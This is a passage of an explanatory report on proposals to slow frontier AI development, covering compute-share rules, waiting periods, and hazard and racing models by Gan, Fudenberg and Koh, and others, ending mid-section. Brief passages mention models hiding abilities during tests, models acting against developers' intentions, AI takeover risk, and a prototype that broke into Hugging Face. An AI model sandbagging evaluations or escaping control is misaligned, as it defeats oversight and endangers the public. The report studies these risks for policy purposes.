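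The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Chinese developers rely heavily on American algorithms and on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), so they would slow down without new American models.

The project estimates that a purely American slowdown could gain at most about a year, the lower end of what Amodei hopes for. An international agreement could gain years or even decades. The one-year figure is a judgement, and it would shrink if Chinese developers turned out to depend less on American work. It also covers the time until China has caught up completely, so the United States would have to speed up earlier to keep some of its lead. The project accepts this and says the country could do so if Chinese dominance became imminent.

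Racing may not protect the American lead either. If American companies can't stop foreign spies from stealing their models, China could have each new model soon after its developer does. A slowdown that gave companies time to improve their security might leave the United States further ahead when it mattered most.

Amodei wants to protect the lead by other means, including tighter restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China and stronger safeguards against model theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures could make an American slowdown safer, but they could also make it harder to reach an agreement with China. The Chinese newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The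 AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

The AI Futures Project's staff agree that the government should slow development sharply once AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about starting sooner, because time spent at today's capability level could use up a lead that would be worth more later. But if the government waits, AI may pass a more dangerous milestone while people are still arguing over whether it has reached this one. All of them favour an immediate trial of moderate limits, such as a safety share of 5% to 20%.

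### Moving resources when a threshold is crossed

The Institute for Progress (IFP) would not slow development yet. Once a company crossed a threshold, IFP would use incentives to move the company's people and compute out of dangerous automated research. Those people and compute could instead be used to serve customers, make models safer, and strengthen society's defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses.

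IFP judges possible government measures by five criteria:

- They should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- They should not slow the spread of existing AI abilities, and ideally should speed it up.
- They should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous.
- They should not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
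- They should not create a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

The minimum shares would do well on the second criterion but badly on the first, because they would cut all capability research, dangerous or not. A voluntary pause fails the fourth criterion because it puts only the cautious company at a disadvantage.

The second criterion responds to the objection that slowing AI delays benefits such as faster economic growth and cures for diseases. IFP takes this objection seriously, but replies that moving compute to customers would bring the benefits of existing models to more people. This would make up for only part of the loss, because some cures may need a more capable model than any that exists. IFP also argues that without a careful plan, a frightened public might demand something worse, such as a ban on new data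 centres.

IFP recommends that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) write guidelines in advance that cover risk thresholds, the human oversight that automated research requires, and plans for moving researchers and compute while keeping the companies commercially viable. The guidelines would not be binding, and crossing a threshold would only lead the government to consider moving resources. A company could dispute the measurement or divide its automated research into projects that each stayed below the threshold. It could also turn down the incentive if staying ahead was worth more. During rapid progress, a dispute lasting a few months might be enough to make the guidelines ineffective.

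### Amodei's steps and principles

Amodei's first essay, in September 2026, proposed a three-step plan. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, much as government supervisors work inside some banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps could overlap, and Anthropic committed to the first unilaterally.

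The first step gives evaluators access but doesn't require companies to wait for them. The second and third steps would limit the pace of development, but the plan did not specify the limits. Elon Musk, who endorsed the essay, said research itself was unlikely to slow down but companies could choose not to release new capabilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding releases would not address the dangers of internal use.

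In his second essay, Amodei proposed two direct legal limits on development. The first would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own trial of such a wait uses 14 days. The second would let an agency block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei prefers this second rule to limits on compute but gives no values for the thresholds. Without those values, it is impossible to tell whether the rule would stop any model.

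The other principles would help an agency decide when to act. Mynavi News lists mandatory risk assessments when a company starts training a frontier model, when it starts using the model internally, and before release. It also lists testing by the government or licensed outsiders. thezvi doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's AI safety law and keeps a separate policy of its own.

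Amodei's proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that the leading companies can afford large legal teams and would use the rules to keep others out. Exempting smaller companies partly addresses this objection, but a newcomer would face the full burden just as it became a serious competitor. A waiting period would probably hurt a newcomer less than a minimum customer share would, because the newcomer could use older models for research and would not need customers.

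Le Pogam also asks who would control the officials with the power to shut down AI systems. Amodei would require them to follow clear procedures, but an agency that sets capability thresholds and judges whether safety has kept up would still have a lot of discretion. A fixed waiting period leaves less room for abuse than one the agency can extend.

None of these proposals is likely to become law soon without political change in Washington. President Trump rejected a slowdown after the first essay. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation had largely stalled, but that Democrats, whose leaders want an AI bill, take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. The White House could still resist them.

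### Slowing down and giving evaluators time

A rule can slow AI development without helping evaluators much. Evaluators need the model to stay the same while they test it, or at least need the developer to wait until they finish before using it. METR had four weeks to evaluate GPT-5, so a 60-day wait would have been long enough, but a 14-day wait would not. Under minimum shares, a company can keep training and using a model throughout the evaluation, though with less compute.

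| Rule | What it restricts | What starts and ends it | How a developer could get round it | Time for evaluators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | Training, release, access and publication for failed and similar models | Starts with a failed test; ends at a safety threshold | Train models to pass; save up improvements for later | Yes, for further study after a model fails |
| All compute to customers | All internal compute | Starts by government order; ends when a better rule is ready | Generate training data in advance | Yes, but they need an exemption to test internal models |
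| 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Compute for capability research | Starts by government order; shares change with measured capability | Expand the fleet; trade inference with another developer | No, only slows progress |
| Research models at least nine months old | Use of newer models in AI research | Starts when training finishes; ends nine months later | Relabel research as product or safety work | Yes, before research use; not before release |
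| Risk limit, such as 1% a month | Any activity that takes a company over the limit | Starts when estimated risk is too high; ends when it falls | Press assessors for low estimates | Yes, if assessors require test results first |
| Conditional reallocation | High-risk automated AI research | Starts with consideration at a threshold; no fixed end | Dispute the measurement; split up projects | Only if the guidelines require it |
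| Embedded evaluators, then agreed limits on pace | Secrecy at first; later the pace of development | Access is ongoing; limits not yet specified | Admit evaluators and continue at full speed | Access, but no guaranteed time |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Use of much more capable models to build successors | Starts after training; an agency can extend it | Make many small updates instead of one large one | Yes, before research use; not before release |
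| Block at capability thresholds | Training or deployment | Starts when safety lags behind capability; ends when it catches up | Hide abilities during tests | Yes, while the block lasts |

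## Models of one developer: how much delay lowers risk

An extra year of AI development lowers risk only if people use the year to make AI safer. Nobody knows how much they would achieve, so economists have modeled the consequences of different assumptions. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published several related preprints on the question in November 2026. The main one about a single developer, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), represents rival developers only as a deadline.

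Gan says he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the drafts, and that he checked all of its output. Readers can check the shorter formulas by hand, but the simulated results depend on the code.

### Capability, safety knowledge and hazard

The model covers what Gan calls the "takeoff period", from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The AI Futures Project's example of a risk limit covers the same period. The takeoff period is a later and more dangerous stage than that of the 2026 pauses. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end.

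The developer divides its compute, K, between capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed, their shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. Compute doubles every six months whatever the developer does. Capability grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

Here x is the share of compute used for capability research, and φ(F) is how much the current model speeds up that research. Gan assumes φ is ten times as high at the end of the period as at the start. The exponent ε, the research elasticity, is one half, so a developer needs four times the research compute to double its research speed.

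Safety research builds up knowledge, S, at the rate

dS/dt = aσ · y(s), where y(s) = ½ + ½√(s/0.05)

σ is the knowledge gained per month when safety research has its usual 5% of compute, s is its actual share, and a allows for research being more or less productive than expected. Half of the learning at the usual share needs no dedicated compute, because a developer also learns by studying models it already uses. The other half has diminishing returns. Even if the developer put all its compute into safety research, it would learn only 2.74 times as fast.

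The hazard, or rate of catastrophe per month, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

State hazard, h(F), is the danger of having a model of capability F. It adds up month by month, because a model that runs longer has more chances to act against its developer's intentions. Step hazard, k(F), is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows. It adds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Safety knowledge, S, lowers both hazards in the same proportion, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves them.

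Adding up λ over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe, which here means permanently losing control of AI, is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% probability corresponds to an H of 1.386.

### How much a smaller research share delays AI

Suppose the developer cuts its capability research from 50% to 25% of compute and keeps it there. With compute doubling every six months and an elasticity of one half, its research capacity, (xK)^ε, doubles every 12 months. It needs the same total research capacity to finish as before, but builds it up more slowly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) derives the finishing date, T, from this. With these numbers, the formula becomes

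2^(T/12) − 1 = √(50/x) · (2^(18/12) − 1)

where x is in percent and 18 months is the length of the period at full speed. For x = 25, the right side is 1.414 × 1.828, or 2.586, which gives T = 22.1 months. Halving the research share therefore delays completion by only 4.1 months.

Diminishing returns are part of the explanation. At a given date and capability, a developer with half the compute still progresses at 71% of the speed. If compute did not grow, the period would last 25.5 months, a delay of 7.5 months. Because compute does grow, the slower developer has more of it by the time it reaches each later level of capability, which shortens the delay.

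The elasticity ε is an assumption, but growth in compute would keep the delay short even if ε were higher. If ε were 1, halving the compute would halve the developer's speed at any given moment, but the developer would finish only 5.4 months late.

The same formula can be applied to the AI Futures Project's example of minimum compute shares, which leaves 5% of compute for capability research. At that share, the takeoff period lasts about 33 months, 15 months longer than at full speed. But the project assumes that the published safety research would advance capability as much as another 5% of compute. With an effective share of 10%, the period lasts about 28 months and the delay falls to about ten. The project thinks the United States can accept a delay of about a year, so this side effect could determine whether the rule stays within that limit.

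### What a pause does to risk

During a pause, dF/dt is zero, so there is no step hazard. State hazard continues, because the developer still has its existing models.

A pause also only postpones the step hazard, since the developer takes the same steps later. They become less dangerous only if people learn something useful in the meantime. Gan gives a test for whether another month of waiting lowers risk, assuming that the developer then continues along the same path as before:

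mA > w

m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the state hazard of the paused model. At the start of the takeoff period, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so a month of waiting removes about 0.117 of cumulative hazard. Later, the current model is more dangerous and less hazard lies ahead, so waiting eventually does more harm than good.

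| Use of compute during the pause | Speed of safety learning | Cumulative hazard removed per month, at the start | When pausing starts to add risk |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| All to customers | 0.5 times usual | 0.057 | Month 14.8 |
| Safety research keeps its 5% | Usual | 0.117 | Month 15.9 |
| Capability research's share moves to safety | 2.16 times usual | 0.255 | Month 16.7 |

This conflicts with the view of the AI Futures Project, which prefers slowing down late, partly because smarter AIs could help with safety research. The basic version of Gan's model leaves out this advantage because it assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that early results fully protect later models.

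Gan also tested what happens without those assumptions. If safety research became three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge stopped being useful, the best time to start a 12-month pause would be month 9.2. Starting then would leave a 27% probability of catastrophe, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. With only one of the two changes, the best start would still be within the first few months. The case for waiting therefore depends on stronger models both making safety research much more productive and making much of today's safety knowledge obsolete.

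### The judgement behind the numbers

The model's main weakness is the value of m, which nobody has measured. The value used here, 0.086, means that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. It comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, whose staff say they are highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe.

In that example, a government limit on risk lowers the chance of AI taking control from 75% to about 40%. Gan represented the limit as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, during which compute stands still and safety research keeps its usual share. He then chose σ so that the pause would reduce the probability to 40%:

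0.00235 · (1 − e^(−12σ))/σ + 1.386 · e^(−12σ) = 0.511

The first term is the hazard during the pause, and the second is the hazard that remains afterwards. The right side is the cumulative hazard for a 40% probability. The solution is σ = 0.086.

The model is therefore not evidence that a year's delay would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, because Gan chose its numbers to produce that result. The AI Futures Project didn't claim that a 12-month pause would have this effect either. If its example had put the reduced risk at 70% instead of 40%, the same equation would give σ = 0.0136, less than a sixth of Gan's value.

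The starting risk of 75% is also higher than many other estimates. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. He finds that a lower starting risk leaves some comparisons between policies unchanged, because it scales down every hazard together, but it greatly changes how much risk a pause removes.

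### Restarting with more compute

A developer that pauses while its compute keeps growing can move faster afterwards. "Overhang" can refer to this ability to increase capabilities quickly once restrictions end. *Cruxes for overhang*, from the research group AI Impacts, describes two extremes. The developer might catch up completely with where it would have been without the pause, or it might continue at its old rate and stay behind by the full length of the pause. The actual outcome is probably somewhere in between.

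Gan's model also falls in between. If the developer pauses for 12 months starting in month z, then returns to its usual 50% research share, the finishing date is given by

2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(z/12)

With a 12-month pause at the start, the takeoff period ends after 23.2 months, only 5.2 months later than it would without a pause. Starting the pause in month 12 delays the end by 9.3 months, because less of the takeoff period remains in which to catch up.

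These figures may overstate how well a developer can catch up. AI Impacts points out that developers learn from each large training run and that better models bring in revenue, attract staff and help with research. A paused developer loses some of these advantages, but in Gan's model its compute keeps growing at the same rate.

Catching up after a pause could be dangerous even if the developer still finishes later. AI Impacts argues that time is most valuable for safety work near the end, when researchers have more powerful models and a better idea of what the dangerous ones will look like. Evaluators would also have less time to test each new model. In Gan's model, rushing does not increase the total step hazard, because each gain in capability carries the same hazard at any speed. If very fast progress were disproportionately dangerous, an overhang could cancel some of the benefit of a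 pause.

A rule can prevent a developer from catching up after a pause by limiting the share of its compute that it uses for research. Compute quadruples in a year, so a developer that restarts a year late can follow its original path with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%. It would reach every level of capability exactly 12 months late and could use the freed 37.5% for safety or customers. AI Impacts suggests that policymakers plan in advance for the end of a limit on training, perhaps by raising the limit gradually.

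### Who should give up compute for safety

Extra compute for safety research has to come from serving customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares how much each choice reduces hazard for the same loss of services to customers.

Taking compute from capability research delays development, while taking it from customers does not. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will no longer need after the takeoff period.

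This last factor determines where the extra safety compute should come from. In Gan's baseline, it should come from customers if they will be able to use more than 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff period. Below that threshold, capability research should contribute too. Customers' share would rise from 45% to 95%, well above the threshold, if they could use everything that capability research gave up. If they could use none of it, their share would stay at 45% and capability research should contribute. The threshold applies to customers' share after the takeoff period and is not a recommendation for their share today.

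Gan also asked when to use compute for safety. He supposed that a regulator would let customers lose up to 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If the share of compute used for safety is constant throughout the period, this limit allows a share of 14.8% instead of 5%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%.

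Using more of the safety compute early lowers the probability to 51% for the same loss to customers. Safety gets more than a third of compute at first, and its share returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the later hazard. Customers also lose less early on, because there is less compute to give up and the models are not yet as good. The same approach lowers a starting risk of 25% to 14%. Cutting capability research as well would improve the result by less than one percentage point at this budget.

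The case for early spending would weaken if safety research became much more productive as models improved. It would reverse only if that productivity grew by more than 5.5% a month, or more than threefold over the whole period.

The threshold is much less certain. If capability research normally takes more than 64% of compute, the compute should come from research, however much customer use can be postponed. Gan calculates from Anthropic's registration statement that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. That would favour taking compute from research, but the figure includes free users and other internal work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used half of its compute for research in 2025, which is below the threshold.

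The result depends even more on how much customers value extra services. Gan assumes that four times the services are worth twice as much. If they were worth only 1.4 times as much, the threshold would exceed 100%, and capability research would be the cheaper source of computing in every case. These assumptions are too uncertain to use the model to decide whether a particular company should take computing from capability research or from customer services.

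All these risk figures also depend on the assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff period, for example because an AI still under human control helps make its successors safe. In one case where the danger continues, Gan finds that a constant rule with the same customer budget leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

### Promising both low risk and a short delay

A regulator may want to promise both that monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that no capability will arrive too late. In Gan's main example, the ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each, and the deadline allows a delay of 12 months.

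Whether it can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is. Near the end of the takeoff period, the state hazard would be 2.82 a month without any safety knowledge, about 57 times the ceiling. The hazard falls below the ceiling only if S reaches at least 4.05. At the fitted productivity, S grows by at most 0.236 a month even if all compute goes to safety research, so this takes at least 17.2 months.

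The developer has 30 months: 18 at full speed and 12 of delay. Both promises therefore require

a ≥ 17.2/30 ≈ 0.57

If a regulator can't rule out productivity below 57% of the fitted value, no allocation of compute can guarantee that both promises are kept. The 57% threshold is a minimum, because the calculation assumes that no compute goes to making AI more capable.

Gan then describes a policy that can keep both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the fitted value. The developer uses all its compute for safety research for 12 months. It then follows the original development path with 12.5% of its compute and uses the rest for safety. At 69%, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, but customers receive nothing for 30 months, which a company that depends on customer revenue could hardly accept. Gan leaves open whether any policy works when productivity is between 57% and 69% of the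 fitted value.

A milder version is enough if the regulator can rule out productivity below the fitted value. Its first phase lasts 7.5 months, after which customers receive 39% of compute, safety 40%, and capability research 21%. The risk is again about 8% if productivity equals the fitted value. Customers still lose about half of their services over the first two years.

Because this ceiling is monthly, it allows more total risk over a longer period. Over 30 months, the total can reach 1 − e^(−0.0492 × 30), or 77%, slightly more than the risk at full speed. Gan's policies carry much less total risk only because their hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the period.

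If safety research is less productive than expected, a strict ceiling leads to longer delays. In Gan's simulations, the delay is 25 months at half the fitted productivity and 52 months at a quarter. Under rules that fix compute shares, the dates stay the same and the risk rises instead. A government worried about China would prefer fixed dates, but it would not know how much safety it had gained.

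### If safety research learns little

If safety research gives no protection, a developer that slows down takes the same dangerous steps and spends more months with dangerous models. Gan finds that cutting capability research to 7.7% of compute, which delays completion by a year, raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that limits research to models at least 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points, because it adds most of the extra time near the end, when the models are most dangerous. Gan's formula for constant research shares also shows that, without safety learning, every slower path in the baseline is riskier.

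In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything. The developer waits while its model is relatively harmless, then uses its extra compute (the overhang) to pass through the later stages faster. But this is weak evidence for pausing, because the benefit comes from the overhang and depends on assuming that faster steps are no more dangerous. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk.

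How much an actual pause lowered risk would therefore depend heavily on how people used the time. Even the version that gives all compute to customers assumes that safety learning continues at half its usual speed. A developer that put its safety staff on product work might learn more slowly still. Anthropic has published no measure of how much the safety work during its 2026 delay reduced the chance of catastrophe.

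Gan cites an Anthropic estimate, based on best-effort labels, that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. Such figures measure the effort put into safety but not the protection it produces. A better test would follow a safety method across several generations of models to see whether it reduced dangerous behaviour in each. That would help estimate how productive safety research is and how much early work protects later models.

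### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Gan's model leaves out one important benefit of safety evaluations, which is that people can decide to stop after a bad result. In his model, the developer always finishes the takeoff period unless a catastrophe comes first. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) instead studies a technology when nobody yet knows whether it is good or bad for society.

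People learn about such a technology by doing and by waiting. A firm discovers some effects only when it develops or deploys the technology on a larger scale. Other effects appear with time, even at the same scale. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that nobody can reverse an increase in scale, so scaling up is risky, but waiting delays any benefits.

Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up by each date. The regulator sets the cap to match the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. New evidence can change how quickly the cap rises. The firm may scale up more slowly without penalty.

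Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best worst-case result, even if the regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned. If the firm knows nothing extra, the regulator can't do better than choose the path itself. If the firm knows more, it may decide to stay below the cap. The model assumes that the firm is less cautious than society because it ignores some harms or captures more of the gains, so if the firm chooses to slow down, society benefits too.

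They also show that if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, then among policies with this guarantee, only the adaptive limit never gives the regulator a reason to replace it. The adaptive limit therefore works without a binding promise to keep it. Both results still hold if waiting also gives researchers time to develop protections.

The proofs don't give a number for the cap, so a regulator would need its own estimate of the danger. It would also need a reliable way to measure how far the technology had advanced, and the power to stop a firm at the limit. The assumption that nobody can undo an advance is too strong in some cases. A developer can withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with its prototype after the Hugging Face breach, although the developer's researchers could still know how to build another one.

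For AI development, an adaptive limit could work much like an evaluation gate, with the regulator raising the cap only if the evaluation results were good enough. A fixed waiting period ends on schedule regardless of what the evaluators have found.

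## Models of competing developers: why a pause is skipped

A developer that pauses falls behind if its rivals continue, so its decision depends on what it expects them to do. Game theorists study such decisions by looking for equilibria, combinations of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own. In several models of AI races, every developer would be better off if all of them slowed down, yet racing is an equilibrium.

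### A race with a single choice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. In this model, skipping a safety evaluation amounts to choosing a lower s.

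A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, its payoff is 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth es. But in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to fail. The gain and the loss balance when es/μ = 1/n, so the equilibrium safety level is

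s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if this exceeds 1. Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
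| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is always safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team cuts safety to compensate. If all capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety when the runner-up is close behind. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge if enmity between teams is low and skill matters little.

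The teams in this model choose once and can't respond to one another, so none of them can slow down on the condition that the others do too. When developers can watch one another and respond, information about progress may have the opposite effect, so this result doesn't mean that they should hide their progress during a pause.

### Racing and pacing over time

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which two firms each set a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents how far alignment research or institutions have advanced, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

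There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. As with the state hazard in the single-developer model, the danger continues during a pause until safety catches up.

A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate a and shrinks with its rival's at rate b. Suppose, for illustration, that a = 0.20, b = 0.10, g = 0.5 and the discount rate r = 0.15, all per year. Both firms start at the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant h.

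If both firms pace, they advance at speed g and stay on the threshold. Their profits grow by g(a − b), or 5% a year, without any risk. As a multiple of its current annual profit, each firm is worth

1/(r − g(a − b)) = 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10

If both race, profits grow by 10% a year, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits in the same way as a higher discount rate. Each firm is then worth

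1/(r − a + b + h) = 1/(0.05 + h)

This is less than 10 when h exceeds 0.05, a chance of disaster of about 5% a year. Above that level, both firms prefer pacing. At h = 0.08, for instance, racing is worth 7.7, so pacing together is worth 30% more.

But neither firm can choose joint pacing by itself. The table below gives the value to one firm at h = 0.08 if both firms never change speed.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
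|---|---:|---:|
| Firm paces | 10.0 | 4.3 |
| Firm races | 12.5 | 7.7 |

If a firm slows down while its rival races, the firm's value falls from 7.7 to 4.3. The danger remains because the rival is still above the threshold, and the firm also loses profits to the rival. So if each firm expects the other to race, both race. Racing is also better against a rival that would slow down no matter what the firm did, since the firm's value is then 12.5 instead of 10.

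Pacing can last only because a rival may respond when a firm breaks away. If breaking away starts a race immediately, the firm that does so gets 7.7 instead of 12.5, which is less than the 10 it would get by continuing to pace. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this threat is enough to sustain permanent pacing if both firms value pacing at least as much as a race and racing remains a credible response.

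### The three regions

The outcome depends on whether the hazard is below, between or above two cutoffs, (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a. In the example, these are 0.05 and 0.10 a year.

- **Below 0.05**, racing is an equilibrium and firms can't sustain permanent pacing from the threshold. Either firm can secure at least the value of a race by racing, whatever its rival does, and that is worth more than pacing.
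- **Between 0.05 and 0.10**, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- **Above 0.10**, pacing is an equilibrium, but a strategy of always racing is not.

The upper cutoff comes from the case of a leading firm at the threshold. Each year it holds to speed g, it avoids a hazard of h but gives up 1 − g of capability, and with it (1 − g)a in profit growth. If h exceeds (1 − g)a, the leader gains by slowing for a while, even if its rival never does. A firm level with a racing rival can't reduce the danger this way, because the rival would take over the frontier.

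The middle region becomes wider when firms mostly take business from each other. With a = 1.0 and b = 0.9, the lower cutoff stays at 0.05, but the upper one rises to 0.5. Racing could then remain an equilibrium even if the annual chance of disaster were as high as 39%. In that region the model does not predict which equilibrium the firms will reach, so a public commitment to slow down could help if it made each firm expect the other to follow.

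In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. A leader that slows at the threshold therefore gives up its lead in return for a safer future in which both firms pace. If the firms are too far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up isn't worth it. At h = 0.08 in the first example, two level firms will pause together if safety can catch up within about 2.3 years, but will race if it would take longer.

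The most profitable form of restraint for the firms may not be the safest. Fudenberg and Koh find that when future profits are valuable enough compared with the hazard, there are equilibria in which the firms take turns at risky development and earn more than they would by pacing.

### Models that rivals cannot see

The threat of a race deters a firm from racing first only if its rival would find out. In another version of the September model, each firm sees its rival's new capability only when the rival deploys it, after a delay of L years. A firm that secretly races during this delay has a lead of L(1 − g) when its rival responds.

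Applying their formula to the first example gives the longest delay at which the firms can still sustain pacing:

| Hazard per year | Longest delay |
|---:|---:|
| 0.052 | about five months |
| 0.06 | about two years |
| 0.08 | about eight years |

Secrecy can easily erase a small advantage from pacing, and strong rivalry has a similar effect. With a = 1.0 and b = 0.9, the longest delay at a hazard of 0.08 falls from eight years to about seven months.

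A developer that holds back a release for safety can make this problem worse, because its rivals find out later what the model can do unless the developer or an outside evaluator tells them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay, though the evaluators' findings would have to reach the rivals.

This version assumes that an internal model produces neither profit nor danger until it is deployed. The prototype that broke into Hugging Face shows that a model can be dangerous before then. A firm that took this danger into account would have less reason to race in secret, because the risk would begin before the profit. But if it ignored the danger, it could cause a disaster before its rivals knew the model existed.

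### When a stop is permanent

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) starts from this exchange and studies two firms that can each stop but cannot resume.

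In this model, the danger comes only from advancing the technology. Once both firms have stopped, they keep their profits and face no further risk. If each sees immediately when the other stops, competition can't push them past the level at which a firm would no longer advance even if its rival stood still. Either firm can therefore stop at that level, knowing that the other will see it and stop too.

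When firms learn of a stop only after a delay, the first to stop is in a worse position. Its technology stands still while its rival takes its customers, and the danger continues until the rival notices. If the delay is too long, racing forever becomes an equilibrium. In a version with constant hazard, the longest average delay at which a firm would still gain by stopping first is

(h − a + b)/(ra)

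With the same a, b and r as in the first example and a hazard of 0.25 a year, this threshold is five years. Stopping together would be worth 6.7 times current annual profit, twice as much as racing forever. But if detection takes more than five years on average, the firms could still race forever, which would make an eventual disaster certain, although they could also both stop.

If firms detect each other's stops more quickly, every equilibrium in this version ends in a stop. Each firm would still rather stop second, after advancing a little further. The wait this causes is short if detection is fast, because the second firm gains only the extra profit it can earn before it notices that the first has stopped.

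Faster detection can do harm when the firms don't trust each other. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may never be willing to stop. The two could agree to stop on the same date, but each would be tempted to continue until it had confirmed that the other had stopped. Faster detection reduces what a firm loses by waiting for this confirmation. But it also makes stopping first safer, because a willing rival will follow sooner.

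Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which each firm sees only an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. Which of these effects dominates depends on the average monitoring delay. If a period in the example is a year, an agreed stop is possible when the delay exceeds about 2.3 years. When the delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, the firms race forever in every equilibrium. Below seven months, a firm can benefit from stopping first, and it is again possible for the firms to stop. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore end an agreement that a larger improvement would have supported.

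The example assumes a very high hazard of 1.0 a year, so its delays are not estimates for real companies. It also assumes that a stop is permanent, whereas the pauses of 2026 were all temporary. If firms can resume, the threat of resuming may support an early stop, as in the September paper, but it can also keep a race going past the level at which permanent stops would have ended it.

The risk may also continue after firms stop. In that case, a firm compares the gain from advancing with only the increase in risk, because it faces the existing risk whether or not it advances. A severe risk that is the same at every level of technology therefore gives it no reason to stop. Raising the risk by the same amount at every level even prolongs the race, since firms then have less future profit to protect.

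### Three developers competing for leadership

To quantify the effect of competition, Gan extended his single-developer model of the takeoff period to three identical developers. Each developer chooses a constant share of its compute for capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and customers get the rest.

A catastrophe caused by any of the three developers destroys the future value of all three. Otherwise, half of the industry's value goes to the winner of a contest for commercial leadership, and the three share the other half equally. Each month that a developer finishes ahead of a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by about 1.08. If all three finish together, each has a 33% chance of winning. A developer that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance, and one that finishes six weeks behind them has about a 31% chance.

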